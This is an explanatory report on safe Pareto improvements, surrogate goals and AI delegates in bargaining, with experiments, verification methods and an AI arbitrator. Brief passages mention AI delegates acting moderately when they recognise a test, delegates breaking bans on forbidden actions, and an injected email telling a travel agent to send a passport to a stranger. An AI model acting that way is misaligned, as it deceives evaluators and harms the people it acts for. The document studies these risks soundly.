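All three settlements benefit both countries, but each country prefers a different one. If Aliceland insists on the first and Bobbesia on the last, they may end up with no SPI. Their dispute resembles the *Nash demand game*, in which two players each claim a share of a sum and receive their claims only if the claims add up to no more than the sum. Every exact division of the sum is an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't determine which one to expect. Here the even settlement is an obvious compromise, but a less symmetric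 dispute may not have one.

Oesterheld accepts that in some games, choosing an SPI is no easier than choosing an equilibrium in the original game. But in other games, every SPI that leaves no room for further improvement makes a clash much less harmful for everyone. In the desert example, winning the desert rather than losing it is worth 2 to each country by default, while getting the best settlement rather than the worst is worth only 0.125 on average. Even the country that gives way completely gains 0.1875. A principal can therefore still do well by accepting whatever settlement the other proposes.

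The harm from a disagreement depends on what the programs do when they don't match. Oesterheld and Conitzer's programs punish any mismatch, so two countries that named different SPIs would certainly go to war, whereas by default they would do so only one time in 16. The countries could instead tell their commissions to play the original game if the instructions differ. A disagreement would then lose them only the improvement, but they would have no protection against a country that binds itself to an armed demand. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution with the Pareto meet minimum, a floor that the parties can reach without agreeing on a favourite SPI.

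The choice of SPI also affects how hard the parties will want to bargain, because an SPI that favours one side after a clash rewards that side for provoking one. If Aliceland gets the desert after every clash, it gets 2 from demanding regardless of what Bobbesia does, so it has even more reason to appoint a commission that always demands. Bobbesia should therefore object to this settlement not only because of its own share after a clash, but also because the settlement encourages Aliceland to demand.

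### How often random games produce a dispute

Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their 350,000 random two-player games to measure how often this problem arises. For each game and method, they calculated each player's gain from every available SPI, again treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely. They counted a dispute if both players could gain but preferred different SPIs.

They then used two ratios to measure how severe these disputes were. The *concession ratio* is the share of its largest possible gain that a player receives under the other player's favourite SPI. The *compromise ratio* is the share it receives under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximises the product of the two players' gains.

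| Method | Games in which both can gain | Games with a real dispute | Disputes as a share of games in which both can gain | Concession ratio | Compromise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 2.7% | 35% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 5.4% | 53% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0.2% | 3% | 0.46 | 0.82 |
| New goals, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 0.7% | 9% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
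| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 7.4% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Token game | 8.0% | 3.2% | 39% | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Token game with burning | 8.0% | 3.2% | 39% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Token game with payments | 13.3% | 8.4% | 63% | 0.09 | 0.62 |

Principals who set new goals without payments rarely disagree about which SPI to choose. One likely reason is that they can only match actions with other actions, which leaves few SPIs, and the same one is often best for both. When they do disagree, the one who gives way still gets nearly half of its largest possible gain, or three quarters if the principals may copy actions.

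Payments raise the share of disputes from 3 to 61 per cent for new goals and from 39 to 63 per cent for token games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld explain that payments let players redistribute gains, so that what one receives the other loses. For example, suppose two SPIs are available without payments, one that gains the players 3 and 2 and another that gains them 1 each. Both players prefer the first. If payments also let them divide its total gain of 5 however they like, each wants as much of it as possible.

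Payments create some of the disputes as well as many of the improvements. With new goals, the players favour the same SPI in 6.2 per cent of all games without payments, but in only 4.7 per cent with them. Any game that allows an SPI without payments also allows one with them, so in at least 1.5 per cent of all games, payments must have caused a dispute where there was none before. They also add SPIs in another 5.7 per cent of games. Under token games with payments, a player who concedes everything keeps on average only 9 per cent of its largest possible gain. A compromise leaves each player with 62 per cent, and other standard compromises gave very similar results.

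These figures probably understate how hard it is to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that everyone knows what each SPI is worth to each player. In practice, this depends on how each player thinks the delegates would have acted, and players have reason to misrepresent their beliefs. Private information makes agreement harder still, a point Baumann makes about threats in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A player may also turn down an SPI that would benefit it, in the hope that others will think it needs a better offer next time.

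The selection problem limits how much SPIs can achieve, but they can still be worthwhile. If the parties can fall back on default play when they disagree, then at worst they go without an SPI. Overconfidence might even make agreement easier. A parliament that is certain its commission will prevail expects no clash, so it has no reason to care which settlement would follow one. It could still pretend to care to win a concession elsewhere.

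## Whether AI delegates would play the substitute game as they would the original

Even if principals change nothing else, altered instructions and token games protect them only if their delegates play structurally identical games in the same way. Renegotiation programs don't need this assumption, because they compute what the default programs would have done in the original game.

### Why a good reasoner might ignore the description

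In game theory, payoffs include everything a player cares about. If two games have the same payoffs, a player has no reason to act differently in them unless it expects the other player to. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change this, so in Chicken's token game with payments, a delegate should dare if it would have dared in the original game with the same forecast of the other player's move.

The delegate's forecast of its opponent's move is harder to hold constant. A delegate may look for clues in the names of the moves or the story around them, as people do with Schelling's focal points. It might expect an opponent to be more cautious about a move called "invade" than about the same move called "option B". Better reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because a delegate that ignores a clue its opponent uses will forecast badly. Two delegates can safely ignore the description only if each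 expects the other to ignore it too.

A delegate doesn't have to be clever to meet the requirement. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) separates competence from *strategic robustness*, which means choosing actions with the same frequencies when only the wording of a game changes. A model can be robust because it ignores the game altogether. That would be enough for a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), as long as the model also avoids strictly dominated actions.

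Even if delegates dare as often in the substitute game as in the original, this guarantees less than the definition of an SPI requires. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a delegate may dare on one run and swerve on the next. If two such delegates choose independently and keep the same frequencies in both games, each principal does at least as well on average with the substitute. But no one can say that a particular clash in the substitute game replaced a particular war in the original.

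### The same payoffs in different words

Early language models were far from robust to changes in how a game was described. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues reconstructed results from the published charts of an older study by Lorè and Heydari, which ran each game 300 times per description. In Chicken, with the same payoffs, GPT-4 never cooperated when the players were described as chief executives at a business meeting, but cooperated 99 per cent of the time when they were described as friends looking for a compromise.

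Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, changed the description of a Prisoner's Dilemma step by step. Four open models each played 50 rounds against a copy of themselves and named an action without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the first player's average rate of cooperation:

| Description | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
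|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as a Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, payoffs doubled plus 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models hardly responded to the change in payoffs, but their cooperation fell by 48 to 64 percentage points when the actions were no longer called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also examined the layers of the smallest model. With the original words, its later layers shifted strongly towards cooperation before the last layer partly reversed the shift. With "Circle" and "Square", the later layers showed no such shift.

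The experiment used older models, and it doesn't reproduce the contests that SPIs are meant for, because cooperation is strictly dominated in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. It does suggest the easy precaution of naming the substitute moves after the original ones, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld already do with the tokens in their seaway dispute.

Rescaling may not be as harmless as the table suggests. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports on five commercial models that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at ten payoff scales and in five languages. Changing only the scale substantially altered cooperation, often in opposite directions for different models, and the effect depended on the language. Token games usually shrink the differences between payoffs, so a delegate that is more cautious when the numbers are large may dare more often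 when it would lose 2 in a clash than when it would lose 9.

The broadest evidence on more recent models comes from *GT-HarmBench*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026). They turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as one of six simple games, and tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. One version gave the models only a story, another added explicit payoffs to the story, and a third gave only the payoffs.

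Adding payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by an average of 7.7 percentage points, and lowered the share of choices that were best for the players' total welfare by 10.6 points. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since a model that reads only a story has to guess the payoffs. When the Prisoner's Dilemma was presented as payoffs alone, the models chose the equilibrium action 91 per cent of the time on average. When they were given only the story, both copies of a model cooperated 47 per cent of the time.

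The order in which a prompt lists the options can also matter. In a game where two players only have to choose the same option, Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired different models in the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to meet but prefer different places. In 11 of 12 pairings, the models met mostly or always at the place the first player preferred, which was also listed first. Either being the first player or the order of the list could explain this. In games where one player must give way, a substitute game that changed such details might change which player does.

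### Whether newer models are steadier

The evidence doesn't show that newer models are steadier in general. When Cobben and colleagues added payoffs to the stories, the welfare measure fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the older GPT-4o, and rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models did better when the researchers shuffled the options, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet losing only 3 to 6 points.

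Reasoning helps most where the game has a clear answer. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers all 144 basic games with two players and two actions. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, almost always played the equilibrium in games solvable by removing dominated actions. In the 18 games with two equilibria, its pairings coordinated only 44 to 56 per cent of the time, while people coordinated 47 to 53 per cent of the time and the three other models 17 to 33 per cent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that reasoning models excel when the best solution is explicit but lag when they must adapt to an opponent.

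This pattern fits half of the case for SPIs. If reasoning models avoid dominated actions but still can't settle on an equilibrium, principals who delegate to them could benefit from an SPI. But an SPI also requires the models to play the remaining game the same way when it is described differently, and high scores in games with a clear answer are little evidence that they would. The most useful experiment would give current models a game like Chicken with fixed payoffs and vary only the names, the order and the story. The experiments described here only partly do this.

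### When a clash no longer frightens

In a token game, a delegate has no reason to take a clash lightly, because the parties will really suffer the payoff it leads to. Altered instructions require more of delegates, since in the Demand Game the commissions must treat an unarmed quarrel as if it were as bad as a war, even though they know it would hardly hurt their countries.

Suppose that by default Alice and Bob each demand the desert one time in four. Bob and his country then both average 0.75 whether he demands or refrains. The parliaments now adopt the unarmed game and tell both commissions to value a clash at −3, but Bob can't take an unarmed clash quite so seriously and values it at −2. If Alice still demands one time in four, demanding is worth ¼ × (−2) + ¾ × 2 = 1 to Bob and refraining is still worth 0.75, so he always demands.

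Aliceland gets 1 when Alice also demands and 0 when she doesn't, so its average payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.25, while Bobbesia's rises from 0.75 to 1.75. The change prevents every war but leaves Aliceland worse off than before. If Alice foresees Bob's behaviour and still regards a clash as terrible, as instructed, she gives way every time and Aliceland gets nothing.

Bob reacts so strongly because he was indifferent to begin with. A language model might shift less abruptly. As long as Alice's behaviour stays the same, Aliceland is worse off than by default only if Bob demands more than half the time. If he demands 40 per cent of the time, Aliceland still averages 0.85, because the benefit of avoiding war outweighs the loss from Bob's tougher play. But that benefit depends on how likely war was by default. The principals turned to an SPI to avoid estimating that likelihood, and they have to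 estimate it if the delegates' play shifts.

Cobben and colleagues added text to the Chicken scenarios that described either an exchange of messages or a binding contract. Models often drove straight on when told that the other party would swerve. The share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. A description meant to make cooperation easier can therefore make models more aggressive, although neither the messages nor the contracts were SPIs.

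### Giving language models a surrogate goal

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce the required behaviour directly. They wanted a language model to respond to a threat to burn money as it would to a threat to spend the same money on harming its user. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the money it would have spent on spreading them.

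The researchers compared four methods:

- A single prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning*, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it used to answer ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure first asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then has it translate any such threat into an ordinary one, and finally asks for a response to the translation. Each step starts a new conversation.
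- A variant of this procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the translation.

The three-step procedure doesn't need the assumption about similar games. The model that decides whether to give in receives only an ordinary threat, so it can't take a surrogate threat less seriously. If detection and translation are perfect, its possible responses have the same probabilities as before. Oesterheld and colleagues give this as a reason for using separate conversations, since a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that a threat can't hurt its user.

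For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in before and after the change. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking held across the models they tested, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to translate many of the threats, so the three-step procedure produced results for only 55 of that model's 101 scenarios.

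A surrogate goal should not affect anything else the model does. To check this, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' decisions by at most roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and by more than 10 when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's scores. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on test scores.

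The researchers had to shape the models' ordinary behaviour before they could test surrogate goals. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made a surrogate goal trivial. Even strong models often gave in as readily to pointless threats as to harmful ones, for example when someone threatened to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that made the responses more varied and told the models to ignore pointless threats. The results show that a model can be made to respond to one kind of threat as it does to another, but they don't show that its original response was sensible.

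Even small errors can make a threatener return to the original target. Suppose that in Baumann's example, when Bob threatens the surrogate, Alice's delegate meets his demand for 10 only 57 per cent of the time instead of 60. His average gain falls from 4 to 3.55, so he gains more by threatening Alice's life.

To leave a margin for such errors, DiGiovanni suggests that the delegate treat a surrogate threat like an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out, where α is greater than 1. Suppose that destroying the surrogate would cost Bob 3, and that Alice's delegate aims to yield as often as it would to a threat on her life that would cost him 5, so α is 5/3. Even if the delegate yields 3 percentage points less often than it aims to, Bob gains 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 3 = 4.41 from the surrogate threat, still more than 4.

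The experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues didn't include a threatener that could choose its target. They suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. They also limited the model to giving in or refusing. If the restaurant owner could answer damaging rumours with an advertising campaign, it would be unclear which response to burned money should correspond to that. Real negotiations offer many such options, and both fine-tuning and translation need a clear counterpart for each.

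### Whether models understand the idea

A delegate can meet the assumption about similar games without having heard of SPIs. Understanding SPIs matters more if AI systems advise on commitments or choose which to make. For example, two systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource before either sees what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out a later SPI, including when a user asks for such commitments, and whether they fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable.

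Other planned tests will examine the models' reasoning. Some will check whether a model that has read a definition can tell what counts as an SPI. Others will look for refusals based on confusion about other parties' incentives, overconfidence about questions experts still dispute, and hasty decisions when there is time to learn more. The researchers want to start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to further agents. They will also try simple remedies, such as giving a model explanatory material.

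DiGiovanni's agenda links to a preliminary example but doesn't report any results. It says that current models are, "anecdotally", mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with substantial context, though they help with some tasks. This impression comes from researchers who use the models and isn't backed by a published score. The Center is also developing a benchmark of research tasks, such as spotting where a text confuses different notions of what someone would have done without an SPI. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how far results from current systems will apply to later ones.

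Better understanding could even make a delegate less suitable, if it leads the delegate to take a harmless clash less seriously.

### Whether delegates follow their instructions at all

Altering a delegate's instructions has no effect if the delegate ignores the payoffs in them. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had four small open models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of their 53 scenarios, the payoffs favoured an equilibrium of pollution and inaction. When the agents were given descriptions of their roles and motives, they almost never reached that equilibrium, even if they also had a complete payoff table. Given only the table, the two Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time, while the Llama and Mistral models still didn't. A delegate playing a peace-loving envoy might likewise disregard an order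 to value a clash at −3.

A delegate might also do something its instructions forbid. In the Demand Game, even a low rate of violations would cancel the benefit. Suppose both commissions play the unarmed game as intended, so that each country averages 1 instead of 0.75, but Bob's commission sends the army anyway with probability *e*. Aliceland gets −5 in those cases, so its average falls to 1 − 6*e*. If Bob's commission breaks the ban more than one time in 24, Aliceland would have been better off with the original game and its risk of war. Software outside the delegate could block the forbidden moves, but it couldn't make the delegate try hard to avoid a harmless clash.

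## What must be verified and whom the parties must trust

Software that blocks a delegate's forbidden moves reassures the other side only if the other side can confirm that it is running. Every scheme for safer bargaining depends on some such check, but the schemes differ in what the parties have to check and when:

| Scheme | What the other side must be able to check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions | Which actions the delegate may take, and which goals it really acts on | Before play |
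| Surrogate goal | That the delegate gives in to threats against the surrogate as often as to threats against the real goal | Before a threat |
| Token game | That nobody saw the other's move or rigged the lottery, and that each party carried out the action the result called for | Mostly afterwards |
| Disarmament | That nobody took a forbidden action | Afterwards |
| Default remapping | What each party would have done without the agreement | Before play |
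| Renegotiation program | The whole program, including how it would have treated other opponents | Before play |
| Mediator | The announced rule, who has joined, and that the mediator follows the rule | Before and after |

Token games and disarmament require the least verification, because they can be verified after the fact. Renegotiation programs require the most, because the theorems behind them assume exact knowledge of what each program would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this requirement. A principal would give its AI system a surrogate goal and leave all the bargaining to it. The other side could then verify the change of goal instead of working out how hard the system would have bargained without the surrogate goal.

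### What can be checked about an AI system today

Anyone who can read a short computer program can work out how it will respond to any opponent. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write Python programs that play games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each side can read the other's program before play. Each side therefore has to understand only the other's program, not the model that wrote it. But a program short enough to analyse may be too simple for a complicated negotiation.

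A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to any input, but nobody can work out those responses by inspecting the weights. A counterpart with a copy of the network could test it in thousands of situations, but would learn only about those situations. The owner would also be giving its opponent a chance to rehearse the negotiation. A delegate that recognises a test may have good reason to appear moderate. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests remain informative about later behaviour only if testers allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically.

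Special hardware can show which model is running without revealing its weights. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed part of a processor that runs code its operator can't secretly change. It produces a signed statement of what it ran, called an *attestation*. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the four large providers examined offered attested model outputs through the interface customers use. Ansari expects providers to need two or three years to offer this and considers the obstacle commercial, not technical.

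Other sources disagree about how far along this technology is. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service, not covered in Ansari's survey, that already attests which model and system prompt it uses. The paper also says Anthropic has published a design for confidential processing, whereas Ansari found no such documentation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) considers running large models entirely inside sealed environments impractical because of limited memory and lost speed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), attackers can extract secrets from such environments by measuring their power use and timing.

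A cryptographic proof that a model produced a given output would remove the need to trust the hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The paper's method takes milliseconds because it checks only a random sample of the computation, so it offers statistical evidence instead of a full proof.

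Logs are easier to obtain. Some providers already authenticate records of an agent's *tool calls* (its requests to outside software), but Ansari notes that outsiders can't yet verify these records independently. Providers also let customers inspect a model's written reasoning, but this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring, verifying and restricting AI systems in use, and considers none of them adequate against a state that has strong technical abilities and runs the system itself. The ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven methods they both assessed. If the ratings are right, two countries in a dispute like the Demand Game couldn't rely on these methods to check each other's delegates.

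An independent auditor could examine what the other party isn't allowed to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used sealed computing for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Even accurate findings can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.

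None of these methods shows what a neural network would have done in other circumstances. If they all worked perfectly, Aliceland could confirm that Bob's commission had run a certain model on certain instructions and that the output was a demand for the desert. It still wouldn't know whether Bob would have made the same demand without the agreement, or whether he took an unarmed clash as seriously as a war.

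Careful design can avoid part of this problem. In the three-step procedure that Oesterheld and colleagues tested, a surrogate threat is first translated into an ordinary one, and the model that decides whether to give in receives only the translation. If attested hardware confirmed this, the other side could be confident that the model treated both kinds of threat alike, even without understanding how the model decides. The other side would still have to trust the translation, which also comes from a neural network.

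For renegotiation, a sealed environment could run both sides' models against each other to find out what their default bargaining would produce. It couldn't show how a principal that hadn't expected a fallback would have trained its model.

### Checking each action before it happens

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to control an agent's actions without looking inside it. The parties write down, in a formal language, conditions that must always hold. The agent can act only through a gatekeeping program called the Airlock, and must attach to each request a mathematical proof that the action will not violate the conditions. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the Airlock can check it easily.

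In their illustration, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet. There is no valid proof that this booking complies with the contract, so the Airlock refuses it. The agent also receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that request too. The Airlock checks only whether an action would break the contract, so it doesn't need to recognise greed or fraud.

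This would suit disarmament and token games, where the parties promise actions. In the seaway dispute, a court can only punish a country that breaks its promise, whereas the Airlock would prevent the breach if the country had no other way to act. A company might meet that condition by letting an Airlock control the only account it can bid from, but a navy can sail without going through an Airlock.

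The parties no longer have to trust the agent, but they must trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. They may also write a contract that doesn't match what they meant, for example by requiring a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. Ciliberto and colleagues have worked out the scheme for one agent under one contract and leave open whether agents can find the proofs fast enough for practical use.

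### Locking in demands before seeing the other side's

Even perfect verification can come too late. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource, but can verify whether the other has done so only after a delay. If both bind their successors before either can verify what the other has done, they discover the conflict only when neither can back down.

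Suppose the resource is worth 100 and incompatible demands leave both sides with nothing. A system that sees the other's binding demand for 60 does best to ask for 40, so each wants to bind itself first. If a system assigns probability *q* to the other having already bound itself unseen, binding itself to 60 yields 60(1 − *q*) on average, while asking for 40 guarantees 40. Binding is better if *q* is below 1/3. If both systems estimate *q* below 1/3, both bind themselves and get nothing. Faster verification shortens the period in which this can happen, but it also makes each side more confident that the other hasn't yet bound itself.

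One side could promise to withdraw its demand if the other side turns out to have made an incompatible one, but an opponent who knows about the promise can demand 60 and wait for the withdrawal. DiGiovanni points out that an AI system that foresees this may prefer to make its demand unconditional.

The parties could instead submit their programs to a common server, which lets the programs read each other before any of them takes effect. This works only if neither party has already bound itself elsewhere. A renegotiation clause would also help, because two systems that had both locked in a demand for 60 could still replace the resulting conflict with something less harmful. A hasty commitment without such a clause would rule this out. However, a party that waits to learn more may lose its chance at a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if SPIs are harder to arrange once one side has moved.

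Better means of commitment can make conflicts worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship as well as cooperation. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own scheme and suggest requiring additional approval for certain contracts.

### Baumann's obstacles to surrogate goals

In 2018, Baumann described two obstacles to surrogate goals, both of which arise from information the parties lack. One is private information about how attractive each target is to the threatener. Suppose that, in his example of Alice and the platinum sphere, Bob demands 10 and Alice's delegate gives in 60 per cent of the time. Alice believes that Bob would lose 5 by carrying out either threat, in which case he would gain 4 on average with either target. But if Bob privately knows that he would have to pay 7 for the platinum,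 threatening to make the sphere brings him only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 7 = 3.2 on average, so he threatens her life instead.

Alice can guard against this by making the sphere a better target. If her delegate gives in to threats against it 65 per cent of the time, a Bob who would lose 7 by carrying out his threat gains 4.05 and chooses the sphere. But a Bob who would lose 5 now gains 4.75 instead of 4, and Alice loses 6.5 instead of 6. If she also wants to divert a Bob who would lose 20, her delegate must give in more than 80 per cent of the time. The less she knows about Bob, the more bargaining power she has to give up to protect her life. If Bob had no private information, an arbitrarily small concession would be enough.

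The other obstacle is that a surrogate goal should be credible but shouldn't otherwise change how its holder behaves. People infer what others value from what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob can see that she values her life. If she has designed her surrogate goal well, it never affects her behaviour unless somebody threatens it, so Bob has no evidence that she cares about preventing spheres. She could spend money on preventing them to convince him, but her original goals imply that this would waste money. Baumann suggests that advanced AI systems could avoid this dilemma if their builders made the systems' goals transparent to everyone. Today's attestations could show that a system's instructions contain a surrogate goal, but not that the system acts on it.

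### Why no mediator can always arrange the trade

Private information also limits what any mediator can achieve. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns a good and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The valuations are independent, and each can lie anywhere in a continuous range that overlaps with the other's. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can meet three conditions at once:

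- The good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
- Taking part is voluntary, so nobody who knows its own valuation expects to lose by it.
- The mediator needs no money from outside.

A small example shows why. The seller's cost of giving up the good is either 0 or 80, and the buyer's value is either 20 or 100. All four combinations are equally likely, and three of them allow a worthwhile trade:

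| | Seller's cost 0 | Seller's cost 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's value 20** | gain of 20 | no trade |
| **Buyer's value 100** | gain of 100 | gain of 20 |

Suppose a mediator wants to arrange all three trades. A buyer with a value of 20 gets the good half the time, so it will pay at most 10 on average. A buyer with a value of 100 always gets the good, but it could claim that its value is only 20. It would then get the good half the time, which is worth 50 to it, and pay at most 10 on average, so lying would gain it at least 40. To keep this buyer honest, the mediator must leave it with at least 40, and so can charge it at most 60. The mediator therefore collects at most 35 on average across both kinds of buyer.

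A seller with a cost of 80 sells half the time and must receive at least 40 on average to cover its costs. A seller with a cost of 0 could claim a cost of 80 and collect the same amount, so the mediator must pay it at least 40 too. The mediator therefore pays out at least 40 but collects at most 35. Unless somebody covers the difference of 5, the mediator has to give up some worthwhile trades. For instance, at a fixed price of 90, the seller always agrees, but the buyer agrees only if its value is 100. The average gain is then 30, when 35 was possible.

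A mediator can sometimes succeed when each side has only two possible valuations. In this example, it could do so if a cost of 0 and a value of 100 each had a probability of at most 40 per cent. The theorem shows that no mediator can succeed when the two sides' valuations come from continuous ranges that overlap.

SPIs don't contradict the theorem, because they guarantee only an improvement on default play and may leave some gains unused. They also require the parties to know each other's payoffs, an assumption the theorem doesn't make. In a token game, the parties have to choose lotteries that preserve the structure of the original contest. If one country hid how much it would mind a war, the other couldn't be sure that the lotteries did so. McAleer and colleagues' Pareto Mediator also needs the payoffs as input. The outside bettor in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme brings in money but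 expects to break even, so it wouldn't cover the missing 5.

The theorem would still apply to the conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé hope for, unless a party could no longer lie about its valuation. An attestation can prove which valuation a company gave its delegate, but not that the valuation is true.

### Whom a mediator serves

Parties that hand their moves to a mediator have to trust whoever wrote its rule. In Chicken, for example, the rule's writer can favour either driver without breaking any rule. The parties can use attested hardware to confirm that the announced rule is the one running, but they must still judge whether it is fair.

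Parties may be able to manipulate a mediator that uses a language model. In the travel contract, the two sides agree on a model and a prompt to rate hotels, and they accept its rating as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating without being a good hotel. They recommend testing the model on misleading examples and limiting repeated attempts. In their illustration, the agent asks for a second rating of the hotel that pays the commission and gets the same 5, because the contract fixes the first rating.

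Confidentiality also matters, because if the seller in the trading example learned that the buyer's value was 100, it could hold out for a price just below that. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes to attest the model's weights, its inputs and the policy on who may receive which information. Without seeing anyone else's data, each party could confirm that the mediator had used that party's data under the agreed policy. However, if a mediator sends its inputs to an outside company's model, that company also receives the secrets.

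### AI in real arbitration

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by a private decision-maker's ruling. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases, announced in November 2025 that its AI arbitrator was available (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association developed it with QuantumBlack, a McKinsey company, and offers it only for low-value, two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. The AI arbitrator's training material included more than 1,500 of the association's past awards.

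The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a procedure that both parties must agree to; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The AI system summarises their claims and evidence, and they can correct the summaries. It then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final decision. The parties don't see the system's analysis or draft. They can reject the proposed human arbitrator, but Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the association has published no firm guidance on how thoroughly the human must review the system's work.

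The American Arbitration Association (2025) claims that the tool makes cases 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper. These figures can't come from decided cases, because the association published them in an information sheet in October, before the launch. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes the figures to early testing. The figures also don't measure whether the tool's decisions are right.

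A companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, uses the same method to predict an outcome from one party's documents. This may reassure hesitant parties, but it could also help them influence the real system. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) advises parties to write submissions that AI can read easily and notes that they can test these on the simulator. A party that kept revising its case until the simulator favoured it would be making the repeated attempts that Ciliberto and colleagues want to limit. The human arbitrator would then be the other side's main protection.

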